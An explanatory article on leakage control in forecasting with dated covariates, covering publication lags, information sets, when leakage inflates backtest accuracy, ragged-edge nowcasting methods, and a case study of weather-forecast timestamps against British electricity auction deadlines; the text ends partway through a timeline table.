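# Leakage control in forecasting with external covariates: using only what was known at decision time

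## What a forecaster can know at decision time

Leakage control means keeping a forecast, and any test of it, free of information that was unavailable when the forecast was due. It is needed mostly when forecasts use outside variables. For example, electricity traders forecast prices from the wind, economists forecast growth from job figures, and epidemiologists have tried to forecast flu from web searches. People usually test such a method on past data, where the outcomes are already known, before relying on it. If the test includes a number that was published too late to use, it can overstate how accurate the method will be in practice. Much of leakage control consists of keeping track of dates, and the first step is to define exactly which date matters.

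### A retailer's Monday forecast

Every Monday at 09:00, planners at a hypothetical New York retailer forecast next week's sales, because orders to suppliers go out then. Next week's sales are the *target*, the quantity they want to predict. Monday at 09:00 is the *decision time*, the moment by which the forecast must exist, which textbooks often call the forecast origin. The *horizon* is the time from the decision time to the target, here one week. On Monday 23 November 2026, for example, the planners forecast sales for the week that begins on Monday 30 November.

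They could simply extend past sales forward. But firms usually know more than their own sales history, and the textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* lists consumer-confidence indices, advertising projections and weather among the extra information that might improve a demand forecast. An outside variable that helps to predict the target is a *covariate*. "Outside" here means outside the sales series, not outside the firm. The retailer uses five:

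- a promotions calendar, which its own marketing staff write;
- temperature;
- a consumer-confidence index, a monthly survey measure of how households feel about the economy, from a research group named The Conference Board;
- official retail sales for the whole country, monthly, from the US Census Bureau;
- a web-search index, which tracks how often people search for the kinds of goods the retailer sells.

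To find out whether the covariates help, the planners run a *backtest*, in which they forecast past dates as if the outcomes were still unknown. For example, for each of the last 104 Mondays, they fit the model to earlier data, forecast the following week and compare the forecast with actual sales. They use the average error over those Mondays to estimate how well the model will do from now on and to choose between models.

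### The information set

The *information set* is everything the forecaster could have known and used at decision time. To decide what belongs in it, the forecaster needs two dates for each value. The *reference date* is the period or moment the value describes, and the *publication date* is when the value first became available to the forecaster. The delay between them is the *publication lag*. For example, *ALFRED Graph*, a page from the St. Louis Fed's archive of economic data as it stood on past days, lists 17 November 2026 as the release date for October's 0.2% rise in retail sales. The publication lag here runs from October to 17 November.

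The planners also need time to act. They have to download the data, run the model and look at the result before the orders go out. The time between receiving information and acting on it is the *action margin*; suppose it is 30 minutes. The admissibility rule is then:

> A forecaster may use a value only if its publication date is no later than decision time minus the action margin.

Write t for decision time, Δ for the action margin and p(v) for the publication date of a value v, and the information set is

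I(t) = { v : p(v) ≤ t − Δ }.

For the retailer, t − Δ is 08:30 on Monday. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026), a study of British electricity auctions, states the same condition with an auction's closing time in place of t.

The set of values a forecaster can use grows with time, because any value available for one decision is also available for every later one. In Britain, for example, the day-ahead auction, in which traders buy and sell power for the next day, closes at 09:50, and the exchange publishes the resulting prices by 10:00. Another auction for the same delivery day closes at 17:30. A trader bidding in the afternoon can use the morning's price as an input, but a trader bidding at 09:50 can only try to forecast it.

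If a statistical office changes a figure after first publishing it (a *revision*), the new number enters the set as a separate value with its own later publication date, and the old number keeps its original date. A quantity that the planners compute from several values takes the latest publication date among them. For example, a three-month average of consumer confidence takes the publication date of the last month's figure. The same rule applies to a fitted model's parameters, because they are also computed from data.

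### Why the reference date is the wrong date to test

The Conference Board publishes its confidence index at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the last Tuesday of every month, so each month's number comes out before the month is over, according to its release *US Consumer Confidence Improved Again in November* (2024). In 2026 the last Tuesday of November was the 24th, when The Conference Board's *US Consumer Confidence Surged in November* (2026) put the index at 103.3, up from 91.9 in October. The retailer did not have this number at 09:00 on Monday the 23rd. The planners could not have guessed it either, since economists polled by The Wall Street Journal expected 92.2, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026).

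Suppose the planners run a backtest a year later. They download the index as a table with one row per month, and November's row is dated 1 November 2026, a common convention for monthly series. For each past Monday, their code picks the latest row dated on or before that day. For 2, 9, 16 and 23 November it picks 103.3, which the planners could not have used until Monday 30 November. The correct value for those four Mondays is October's, which was published on 27 October. The four backtested forecasts therefore use an eleven-point jump that surprised economists and had not yet been published.

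Dating the rows by the end of the month does not repair this, because the reference date still does not record when the number became public. October's retail sales, dated 31 October, would pass the test on 2, 9 and 16 November, before their release on the 17th. Conversely, the code would withhold the confidence index, dated 30 November, from a forecast due on Wednesday the 25th, although the index had been public for a day.

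The macroforecast documentation page *Forecast-Time Information* separates three choices: which version of the data to use, when each observation becomes usable, and whether a covariate's value may come from the target date itself. The package forbids the last by default and describes allowing it as an "oracle/data-leak benchmark". But it also ignores publication lag by default, so unless the user changes that setting, it treats each observation as available on its reference date, even if it was published later.

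With the publication date, the retailer's position at 08:30 on Monday 23 November 2026 looks like this:

| Covariate | What the planners have | What they do not have |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions calendar | The plan as it stands that morning | Promotions that staff add or cancel later |
| Temperature | Past measurements; published weather forecasts | Temperatures in the target week |
| Consumer confidence | October's index | November's index, due the next day |
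| Official retail sales | The first estimate for October | Later estimates for October; anything for November |
| Web-search index | Whatever the search company has released so far | Searches in the target week |

Rebuilding the middle column for each past Monday gives *point-in-time data*. A *vintage* of a series is the series exactly as it stood on a given date.

The temperature row raises a separate problem because a model that relates sales to the same week's temperature needs the target week's temperature, which does not exist yet. Giles (2013) notes that, in regression forecasts generally, the forecaster must use an educated guess or, better, a forecast from another source. Forecasts that use only inputs available at decision time are *ex ante* forecasts, and those that use covariate values observed later are *ex post* forecasts.

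### Leakage and look-ahead bias

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". For dated data, the admissibility rule defines "legitimately", so *leakage* is the use, in training or testing, of information outside the information set at decision time.

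*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits Kaufman and colleagues with describing leakage through training examples as well as through input variables. If the planners shuffle their 104 weeks at random and hold back a quarter of them for testing, the model will learn from December weeks and then forecast the November weeks that came before them. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, adds a subtler form, in which an analyst prepares the data using quantities estimated from later observations.

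*Look-ahead bias* is the distortion of measured accuracy that leakage causes. Many sources use the phrase for the leakage itself, but leakage can occur with little distortion. For example, if the confidence index has little to do with this retailer's sales, the four stray values of 103.3 are still leakage but will hardly change the backtest results.

Overfitting, like leakage, makes a model do worse in use than its developers hoped. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data, such as a sales spike one March that will not recur, though every input may have been known at decision time. A backtest free of leakage catches overfitting, because accuracy is high on the weeks used to fit the model and poor on the weeks held back. A backtest misses leakage when the leaked input is also present in the held-back weeks, so accuracy drops only when the model goes into service.

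A change in the world after training can also make live forecasts worse, so a leak can be mistaken for one. For example, Rugaber (2026) reports in *US consumer confidence soars with elections in the rearview mirror* that confidence surveys have been unusually gloomy since the pandemic, and that economists consider them a less reliable guide to consumer behavior than they once were. A model that a retailer fitted in 2019 could therefore give the index too much weight in 2026 even if every input was dated correctly. One way to tell a leak from a changed world is to run the backtest code on weeks when the system was already live. Both sets of forecasts then cover the same conditions, so if the backtest does better than the forecasts the planners issued, the inputs are the likely reason.

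Definitions of leakage vary. According to DataEval's *Data Leakage*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also count testing on data from the wrong population as leakage. By that definition, a retailer that tested its model only on ordinary weeks and then used it at Christmas would have a leakage problem. The narrower definition, using information that was not known at decision time, suits dated covariates better, if only because a forecaster can check for it from timestamps before fitting any model.

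### Live forecasts and rebuilt ones

A live system cannot look ahead. At 09:00 on the real Monday, the November index is not yet available. The problem, as Alfalah says of the electricity market, lies in reconstructed history. A backtest runs on a complete archive, which includes numbers that arrived after the decision time, and nothing stops the code from using them.

*It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (Elder, 2014) describes a pure case of leakage. A client was considering an investment system that forecast the next day's direction of a market index with 70% accuracy. Elder eventually reproduced its behaviour exactly with a three-day moving average of prices centred on today, which includes tomorrow's price. An analyst with a historical file can compute that average for every day except the last, but the last day is when a trader has to decide. Elder's impression was that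 the developers had mainly deceived themselves.

The choice of what to forecast can also leak future information. Elder gives the example of a study of dot-com shares that includes only companies still trading today, which leaves out those that failed. A retailer that backtests only on stores now open makes the same error.

Leakage in training can still affect a model in live use, however. If the planners train a model on rows in which early November already contains November's confidence index, the model learns to use the current month's index, but in live use it receives the previous month's. Alfalah calls this mismatch training–serving skew and warns that the model can perform worse "for no visible reason".

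### Hard cases

A forecaster may use a holiday calendar because its publication date is years in the past, even though its reference dates are in the future. On 23 November 2026, the planners know that Thanksgiving falls on the 26th and that their target week opens with Cyber Monday, a major day for online sales. Holidays that governments create at short notice are the exception. On 10 September 2022, Britain declared a bank holiday for 19 September, the day of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral. Calendar files now list it, so a backtest that reads them would include it in a two-week-ahead forecast dated 5 September, three days before the Queen died.

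The promotions calendar is riskier, because staff change it in response to sales. If trade is slow on Wednesday 2 December and marketing adds a discount, the company's database will later show that discount next to the planned ones. A backtest that reads the table would then be using a sign of slow sales from inside the target week. It can use only the plan as it stood on the Monday.

A contract can also fix prices in advance. Suppose the retailer agreed in September what it will pay for coffee through December. The December price is admissible from the day of signing, even if nobody else knows it, because publication date means the date on which the value reached this forecaster. If the contract links the price to a commodity index, the planners know the formula but not the price. Similarly, an electricity trader knows tomorrow's day-ahead prices once the exchange has published them. These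 prices also stay the same after publication. Alfalah compared copies of the series from June and October 2026 and found that none of the 21,143 hourly prices had changed.

Planners can use another organization's forecast if it was published before their decision. Rugaber reports that by 24 November 2026 the National Retail Federation, a US trade group, had forecast a healthy rise in holiday sales. The planners may use that forecast if it was out by Monday morning, but they may not use the holiday sales themselves. Likewise, they can use the economists' 92.2 in place of the November confidence index if the poll had reached them by 08:30. The time attached to a stored forecast can be earlier than its publication. Energy forecasters store weather-driven forecasts under the time the weather model started its run, and for the ten model configurations Alfalah timed, the median wait between that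 time and publication ranged from 2.75 to 6.72 hours.

The last case is a figure published at 08:59 for a decision due at 09:00. It is admissible if the action margin is zero, and may be admissible for an automated trading desk that needs ten seconds, but not for planners who need half an hour. Two forecasters with the same deadline and data feed can therefore have different information sets. Small margins can matter a lot. In summer, one of the weather-driven forecasts in Alfalah's study typically appeared four minutes before the day-ahead auction closed, so a trader who needed five minutes had to use a forecast six hours older.

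The feed also adds delay. The St. Louis Fed's page for October retail sales has an update time equal to 8:36 a.m. in New York, so a forecaster who reads the figure there must treat it as available from 8:36, whatever the official release time. The backtest should allow as much time as the live process has been measured to need. A longer margin discards usable data, while a shorter one includes figures that would have reached the planners too late to change an order.

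## Why leakage inflates measured accuracy, and when it does not

A backtest that uses data from after the decision time should overstate accuracy, because the model has information the planners lacked. There is a short proof of this for squared error, but its assumptions often fail. When they do, a leak can leave measured accuracy unchanged or even reduce it.

### The argument

Let Y be the quantity to forecast, F the information set at decision time and G the information that the backtest uses. The argument runs as follows:

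1. G contains everything in F, plus some later information.
2. Whichever set the forecaster holds, the forecast is the best one that the set allows.
3. The later information changes the forecast.
4. Therefore the expected error in the backtest is smaller than the expected error of an honest forecast.

Under squared error, the best forecast from F is the conditional mean E[Y|F], the average of Y over all situations that look the same to someone who knows only F. We write f for E[Y|F] and g for E[Y|G].

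- The error of f has two parts: Y − f = (Y − g) + (g − f).
- Squaring and averaging gives E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − g)²] + E[(g − f)²] + 2E[(Y − g)(g − f)].
- The last term is zero. Someone who holds G can compute both forecasts and so knows g − f exactly, while the error Y − g averages zero whatever G turns out to contain. If it did not, a better forecast than g would exist.
- That leaves

E[(Y − f)²] − E[(Y − g)²] = E[(E[Y|G] − E[Y|F])²].

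The leak lowers the expected squared error by the average squared distance between the leaked forecast and the leak-free one, so the expected error falls unless the two forecasts always coincide. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that the direction of this result holds for any loss that only the correct forecast minimizes. This includes the loss used for value at risk, a level that a portfolio's losses rarely exceed.

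How much leakage inflates measured accuracy depends on the series. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) treats forecasts made at different times as an important case of one information set containing another. Take a weekly series in which each value is *a* times the previous one plus a fresh shock of variance 1. A forecaster who knows last week's value has an expected squared error of 1, and one whose data stop a week earlier has an expected squared error of 1 + *a*². If last week's value was not yet available at decision time, using it by mistake cuts the measured error from 1.81 to 1 when *a* is 0.9, but only from 1.04 to 1 when *a* is 0.2, a change that would be hard to notice.

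### A worked example

Suppose the retailer's sales move with the whole country's retail sales, which the Census Bureau first estimates and later corrects. Let X be the corrected figure, S the first estimate, N the error in that estimate and U everything else that affects the retailer. All are departures from their averages:

Y = X + U, S = X + N,

where X, U and N are independent and each has variance 1. At decision time the planners have only S.

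A backtest that reads today's data file uses X, so its best forecast is X, with error U and an expected squared error of 1.0. Adding S would not improve the forecast, because N is unrelated to Y.

An honest model uses only S. Half of the variance in S is signal and half is noise, so the best forecast is S/2. Its error is X/2 + U − N/2, so its expected squared error is 1/4 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.5. The formula gives the same gap, because the forecasts X and S/2 differ by (X − N)/2, which has a mean square of 0.5.

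When the planners put the backtested model into service, it gives full weight to the covariate column because they fitted it on X. On Monday morning that column holds S, so the forecast is S, the error is U − N, and the expected squared error is 2.0. Always forecasting average sales would also give 2.0, so the covariate, which halved the error in the backtest, does not reduce it in service.

### Leaks in training, in testing and in both

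In the fourth combination, the planners fit the model on S, without leakage, but test it on X. The forecast is then X/2, and the expected squared error is 1.25.

| Model fitted on | Error when tested on X | Error when tested on S, as in live use |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Testing on X makes either model look more accurate than it will be in use, while fitting on X produces a worse model however the planners test it. A team that leaks only in training gets the worse model but measures its error correctly, at 2.0. A team that leaks only in testing gets the best model available but underestimates its error. A team that leaks in both measures an error of 1.0 and gets 2.0 in use. Refitting on S closes half of that gap. The other half remains because it depends on information the planners will never have on a Monday morning.

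How much this matters depends on how far S is from X. With noise of variance 0.1 in the first estimate, the model fitted on X has a live error of 1.10, against 1.09 for the model fitted on S, a difference few people would care about. With noise of variance 3, the model fitted on X has a live error of 4.0, twice the error from ignoring the covariate, while the model fitted on S has an error of 1.75. The gain from testing on corrected data should grow in the same way. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) offers some support. It compared an epidemic forecast made in hindsight with an ensemble issued live, and the hindsight forecast had its largest advantage, 31%, where the latest data point later changed by a quarter or more.

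The mismatch between training and live use can arise even when every figure the forecaster uses was public at the time. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, describes the conventional practice in economics, which is to estimate the model on the latest vintage available on the day of the forecast. Statistical offices have by then revised most of that history many times, but the last few observations, which drive the forecast, are fresh estimates. So the forecaster fits the model on something like X and forecasts from something like S. The survey's remedy is to estimate the model on early releases, so that the training data are as lightly revised as the live inputs. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, whose work *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) cites, showed that this choice can affect accuracy on new data.

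The training–serving skew that Alfalah warns of in electricity forecasting can also arise without a leak. From 2022 to 2025, one weather-driven forecast was typically about 2.8 hours old at the summer day-ahead auction. In 2026 it was published after the auction closed, so traders had to use an earlier run that was about 8.8 hours old. A model trained on the earlier years now receives older inputs than it was trained on, even though neither the training data nor the live data includes anything published after the auction closed.

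### When leaked data replace information

The proof assumes that the backtest contains everything the forecaster had, plus later information. In practice, a data file with one column for retail sales holds either the first estimate or the corrected figure, so a backtest that uses the corrected figure usually lacks the first estimate the forecaster had.

Leaked revisions can raise measured error when the target depends on what people believed at the time. Suppose planners want to forecast the central bank's next interest rate decision, and the bank reacts to the first estimate, S, because it has no other figure. Then Y = S + U. A model that uses S has an expected squared error of 1.0. A backtest on the revised figure, X, has an error of 2.0, twice as large, because the revision removes the error to which the bank responded.

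Weather-driven forecasts raise the same issue, since a careless query replaces the weather forecast available at decision time with a newer one. The newer forecast is usually more accurate, but in Alfalah's data the leaked inputs ranged from 9% less accurate to 24% more accurate than the admissible ones.

Leaked information can be useful without changing a forecast of the mean. Suppose a leaked variable shows how volatile next week's sales will be, but not whether they will be high or low. The conditional mean stays the same, and so does the squared error. A forecast of the full distribution would improve, however, so a leak that doesn't affect one measure of accuracy can inflate another. Holzmann and Eulert construct a similar case for quantiles.

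### When the model is not the best forecast

Planners forecast with models whose weights are estimated from a limited history, not with true conditional means, so extra information can add more error through estimation than it removes.

Suppose a covariate has variance 1 and a true weight b, and the unpredictable part of sales also has variance 1. Omitting the covariate adds b² to the expected squared error. Including it adds roughly 1/m, where m is the number of weeks of training data, because the estimated weight will be slightly wrong. With 104 weeks, the two increases are equal when b is about 0.1. Including a leaked covariate with a true weight of 0.05 would therefore raise the backtest's expected squared error by about 0.007 compared with omitting it.

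*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) proves that, for a sample of any size, there is one strength of relationship at which a model that includes a relevant variable only ties with a model that has just a constant. Holzmann and Eulert acknowledge the difficulty too. To test their result on data, they have to assume that errors from estimation and from choosing the wrong model become negligible, which they call a "rather strong assumption".

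Leakage can also fail to inflate measured accuracy by chance, because the proof concerns expected errors and a backtest is one random draw. In the earlier example with noise of variance 0.1, leaking X lowers the expected error by 0.09. If everything is normally distributed, the leaked version will still look worse than the leak-free one in roughly one out of fifteen 104-week backtests.

### The exact condition

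It is possible to drop the assumption about best forecasts altogether. Take any honest forecast with error e, and suppose the leak changes the forecast by r. The new error is e − r, and

(e − r)² = e² − 2er + r².

The leak lowers expected squared error only if 2E[er] > E[r²], where e is the honest forecast's error (the outcome minus the forecast) and r is the change the leak makes to the forecast. The left side is large when the changes tend to go in the same direction as the errors. The right side is the expected squared error that changing the forecast adds, whichever way it moves.

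In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) express the same condition in terms of correlation. If the root mean square change is k times the root mean square error, the correlation between change and error, calculated without subtracting the means, must exceed k/2. For example, if k is one third, the correlation must exceed one sixth.

The retail example shows both outcomes. Leaking X into the backtest moves the forecast from S/2 to X. E[er] and E[r²] are both 0.5, so the condition holds and the error falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Best forecasts always have E[er] equal to E[r²], which is twice what the condition requires, so the proof always holds for them. Feeding S to the model fitted on X moves the forecast from S/2 to S. E[r²] is again 0.5, but E[er] is zero because the honest forecast already uses all the information in S. The condition fails, and the error rises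 from 1.5 to 2.0.

Leakage is a particular concern with pretrained models, but it does not always inflate their measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues replaced financial forecasting models trained only on earlier data with versions trained past the forecast date, and the replacements usually did worse. The switch changed the forecasts by 27% to 37% of the typical error. Changes of that size improve accuracy only if their correlation with the original model's errors exceeds about 0.14 to 0.19, and the actual correlations were between −0.01 and 0.04. One plausible reason is that relationships from later years fit earlier markets badly.

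Chen and colleagues state that a forecast that breaks the date rule is still illegitimate even if it loses accuracy. Finding a leak is therefore a separate task from measuring its effect. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) measures the effect in financial backtests as a "Leakage Gain", which is the score under one changed rule minus the score under clean rules, with the model, market, horizon and trading costs held fixed. A positive value shows how much the changed rule inflated the score, not that the model forecasts better.

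### Leaks change which model wins

A leak inflates the measured accuracy of only the models that use the leaked input, and it inflates some of them more than others, so planners can't rely on the backtest to choose between models.

Suppose the planners compare the retail-sales model with one built on the promotions calendar alone, which has an expected squared error of 1.25 both in the backtest and in service. The retail-sales model has an error of 1.0 in the leaky backtest, so they choose it, but its error in service is 2.0. Even a version built without leakage would have had an error of 1.5, higher than the calendar model's. Leakage has led the planners to choose the wrong model, which they cannot correct as simply as an optimistic error estimate.

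*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* found that the same leak can inflate some models' scores much more than others. It compared leaky and clean runs of classifiers on identical data splits, scoring them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised the score of random forests, which average many decision trees, by 2.55 percentage points, but raised logistic regression by only 0.65. A logistic regression that was truly one point better would therefore have looked about one point worse. Choosing input variables with the help of the test labels had the opposite effect, raising logistic regression by about 2.5 points and random forests by 0.74. These were random splits of undated tables, so the sizes do not carry over to time series, but there is no reason to expect leaks in dated data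 to affect models more evenly.

Rankings can also change when the average score barely moves. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) planted leaks in the labelled examples that a pretrained model receives along with each question. The median change in score was close to zero, yet the leaks reversed the order of two models in 32 comparisons. In 20 of these, the models' scores differed by more than 0.01 both with and without the leak, so the reversals were not near-ties. Small changes on individual tasks cancelled out in the average but were larger than the gaps between models.

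Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, forecast inflation, interest rates and unemployment in the United States and the euro area with models that predict several series jointly. Forecasts made from the data as they stood each month ranked the models differently from forecasts made from the final vintage, cut off at the same month. Missing values and revisions mattered more in the euro area, and the larger models whose coefficients change over time were the least affected. Because the monthly data were both unrevised and missing their latest values, this comparison can't separate the effect of revisions on the rankings from that of missing values.

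Leakage can also change how covariates rank in importance. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, forecast US inflation with real-time and with revised data and found little difference in accuracy. But when they measured how much a random forest relied on each of nine inputs, one price index ranked first on revised data and sixth on real-time data. Some of that drop may come from a calculation error. They report revisions to the index's annual inflation rate of up to 11 percentage points, which is implausibly large and suggests that they mixed index values with different base years.

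Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predict the outbreak of civil wars far better than logistic regression does. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) examined 12 papers on the subject that had complete code and data. They found errors in four, which were also the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. Some had filled in missing values using training and test data together, and one had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. The leaks had helped the simple models too, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex ones picked up the spurious patterns more easily.

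### How common leakage is in published research

The civil-war study was part of a wider survey. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews in which researchers had criticized machine-learning work in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and every one of them had found leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types:

- no separate test set;
- preparing training and test data together;
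- choosing input variables on both together;
- duplicate records across the two;
- inputs that the model could not legitimately have;
- training on data from after the test period;
- training and test records that depend on each other, such as two scans of one patient;
- a test sample that does not represent the population of interest.

Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was last updated in May 2024. It had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, which together report 648 affected papers.

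These counts show that leakage gets past authors and referees in many disciplines, but they do not give the share of all papers that contain it. Kapoor and Narayanan could not search systematically, because each field has its own words for the errors, and they present the total as a lower bound. Most of the reviews checked only the text of papers, not the code. The proportions vary widely. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers in law, but in 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging. Several entries rest on a single flawed paper. Medical fields make up the majority, and in a later post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to medicine's greater effort in checking its own work. They suspect the true number of affected papers is far higher.

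A count of affected papers does not show how much accuracy each leak added, so a paper with a trivial error can count the same as one with a fatal error. Roth (2026) makes this criticism of the survey in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* and tried to measure the effects by running leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets. Preparing the training and test rows together changed AUC by 0.005 or less in most variants, and slightly lowered it in one. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised AUC by about 0.04.

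The survey contains even less evidence on dated covariates. Only four of the 41 reviews list temporal leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan define as training on data from after the test data. A covariate that a model uses before its publication date would instead count as an illegitimate input, and a reviewer who reads the paper but not the code would rarely find it.

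## Publication delays and the deadline for using data

A covariate can leak even if nobody revises it. Alfalah found that prices from Britain's day-ahead electricity auction do not change after the exchange publishes them. But an archive files each price under its hour of delivery, not the time the exchange released it. A backtest that looks up tomorrow's price for a trader bidding at 09:50 therefore gives the trader the price they are trying to forecast.

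In economics, publication delays can last weeks and differ between series. Bańbura and Rünstler (2006), in *A look into the factor model black box*, measured how much these delays matter when forecasting euro area GDP growth from 76 monthly series. They used the same data, downloaded on 30 June 2006, for every run, so revisions could not explain differences between runs. Surveys and financial prices came out at the end of the month they described, while industrial production and retail sales, the main "hard" figures on real activity, took six to eight weeks.

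With these delays in place, Bańbura and Rünstler removed groups of series and measured how the model's uncertainty changed. In the first month of the quarter being forecast, removing the surveys raised their uncertainty measure from 0.100 to 0.119, while removing the hard data left it at 0.100. They then repeated the test as if every series were published without delay. Removing the surveys left the measure at 0.091, while removing the hard data raised it to 0.100. Ignoring the delays would therefore have made the surveys seem redundant.

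Ignoring the delays lowered the typical forecast error by at most 0.03, from 0.28 to 0.25, so the mistake would have been hard to detect from the errors. The reversal was also weaker when Bańbura and Rünstler judged the groups by forecast errors, which covered only 32 quarters. By this measure, the surveys and the hard data were about equally useful with the real delays.

### The ragged edge

A table of monthly data that respects these delays has an uneven recent end, because each column stops at a different month. Economists call this the *ragged edge* or jagged edge, and *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) credits the idea to a 1986 paper by Wallis. On 30 June 2006, part of Bańbura and Rünstler's table looked like this:

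| Series | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business confidence survey | known | known | known | known | known |
| New car registrations | known | known | known | known | – |
| Industrial production | known | known | known | – | – |
| Retail sales | known | known | known | – | – |
| Employment | known | known | – | – | – |

Most statistical methods need complete rows. Deleting incomplete rows would discard the June survey, the most recent information in the table, so forecasters have developed several ways to keep it.

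The simplest method is to shift each series by its own publication lag. The row for June then holds June's survey, May's car registrations, April's industrial production and March's employment. Every row is complete, and the model learns how GDP relates to data of exactly those ages. But the ages change within the month. By about 20 July, another month of hard data has been published but no new surveys have, so a forecaster who works both before and after these releases needs two tables and two fitted models.

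Mixed-frequency regression suits a quarterly target with monthly or daily covariates. The best-known form is MIDAS, short for mixed data sampling, which relates the target y directly to the high-frequency values:

y = a + b (w₀xₘ + w₁xₘ₋₁ + w₂xₘ₋₂ + …)

Here m is the latest published month, and a smooth curve with a few parameters sets all the weights w, so even a daily series with 60 past values adds only a few numbers to estimate. The forecaster has to choose m by publication date, because the regression will run with any month in the file. Many policy institutions have relied on an older method, the *bridge equation*. As Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, the forecaster predicts each indicator's missing months with a small separate model, averages the months into a quarter and regresses GDP on the result.

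A *state-space model* treats the ragged edge as a missing-data problem. It assumes that the published series are noisy readings of something unobserved, such as the underlying state of the economy. One equation describes how that state changes from month to month, and another describes how each series depends on it. An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the estimate of the state using whatever readings are available.

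To see why a missing reading matters so much, suppose that before any June data arrive, the estimate of June's state has an error variance of 1. A survey measures the state with noise variance 1, and industrial production measures it with noise variance 0.25. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the weights on the earlier estimate, the survey and industrial production are in the ratio 1:1:4.

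- If both readings are available, the survey gets a weight of 1/6, production gets 4/6, and the error variance falls to 1/6.
- If production has not come out, the survey gets a weight of 1/2, and the error variance falls only to 1/2.

The delay triples the survey's weight. In a backtest that ignores the delay, the survey gets too little weight and the error variance is a third of its true value. Bańbura and Rünstler found a larger effect of the same kind.

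All these methods require knowing which values were missing on each past date. Bańbura and Rünstler took the pattern of missing values in their June 2006 download and applied it to every earlier month. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Selection with a Very Large Number of Predictors* (2015) did the same for US data with a single monthly file, in which one series lacked its latest month and another its latest four months. This shortcut is reasonable if publication delays never change.

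### Three times for one forecast

In weather-driven electricity forecasting, publication delays last hours, and the deadline for using data can fall during a delay. Alfalah studied 128,656 runs of wind power, solar power and electricity demand forecasts for Great Britain from one commercial archive. The runs were based on ten weather-model configurations and covered delivery days from January 2022 to September 2026. Alfalah matched them to two deadlines on the day before delivery, 09:50 for the day-ahead auction and 17:30 for the afternoon auction.

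A weather model run has an *issue time*, when the model starts, a *publication time*, when clients can first see the run, and a *finalisation time*, when its values stop changing. The archive files each run under its issue time. Publication and finalisation times differ because the vendor publishes a run in pieces as the model works through later hours. Alfalah checked this by polling the vendor's system every 60 seconds for an evening. Three new runs appeared 1, 9 and 36 seconds after their recorded publication times. The recorded finalisation time of one of these runs then changed 77 times over the next 100 minutes.

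An analyst who rebuilds the past can use any of the three times to pick the latest run before a deadline.

- The issue rule takes the latest run that the weather model had started. This is the easiest query to write, because the archive is indexed that way.
- The publication rule takes the latest run that clients could see. The run is the right one, but the archive keeps only its final values, which may differ from those on the trader's screen.
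- The finalisation rule takes the latest run whose values had stopped changing. Everything it supplies was available, though it can pass over a newer run that the trader could have used.

The issue rule failed far more often than an occasional glitch would explain. For six of the ten configurations, it picked a run that clients could not yet see on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions. The table gives the share of days for five of the ten, from the US weather service's GFS model, the German service's ICON and the European centre ECMWF:

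| Weather model | Day-ahead, winter | Day-ahead, summer | Afternoon, winter | Afternoon, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 0.6% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| ICON, main runs | 1.0% | 23.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| ICON, short-range runs | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ECMWF, midnight and noon runs | 0.0% | 0.1% | 57.0% | 100% |
| ECMWF, 06:00 and 18:00 runs | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

In the GFS row, whether the forecast arrives before the auction closes depends on the season. Weather models run on UTC all year, while the auction follows British clocks, which are an hour ahead of UTC in summer. The 06:00 UTC run of GFS typically comes out at about 09:33 UTC. That is 17 minutes before the auction closes in winter, at 09:50 UTC, but 43 minutes after it closes in summer, at 08:50 UTC. A team that checked its data only on winter days would therefore have found almost no problems.

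Time zones can also cause leakage even when an analyst follows the publication rule. An analyst who writes the deadline as 09:50 UTC all year will pick an unpublished GFS run on 98.9% of summer days.

The 57.0% in the ECMWF row is an average over periods with different delays and doesn't describe any one of them. Until 2024, ECMWF's noon run reached clients at about 17:47 UTC, after the winter deadline for the afternoon auction. Then the vendor's delays for ECMWF runs fell by 0.6 to 1.4 hours, and the run began to arrive in time. The delay for ICON's morning run grew from 2.68 hours in late 2021 to 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. An analyst who measured either delay once and hard-coded it would have had the wrong value a few years later, with no error message.

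### One summer morning

The three rules give different results for ICON's summer runs. The times below are in British Summer Time and are based on the median delays over the whole study period.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | ICON's overnight run starts (midnight UTC) |
| 03:46 | Clients can see the overnight run |
| 04:40 | The overnight run is final |
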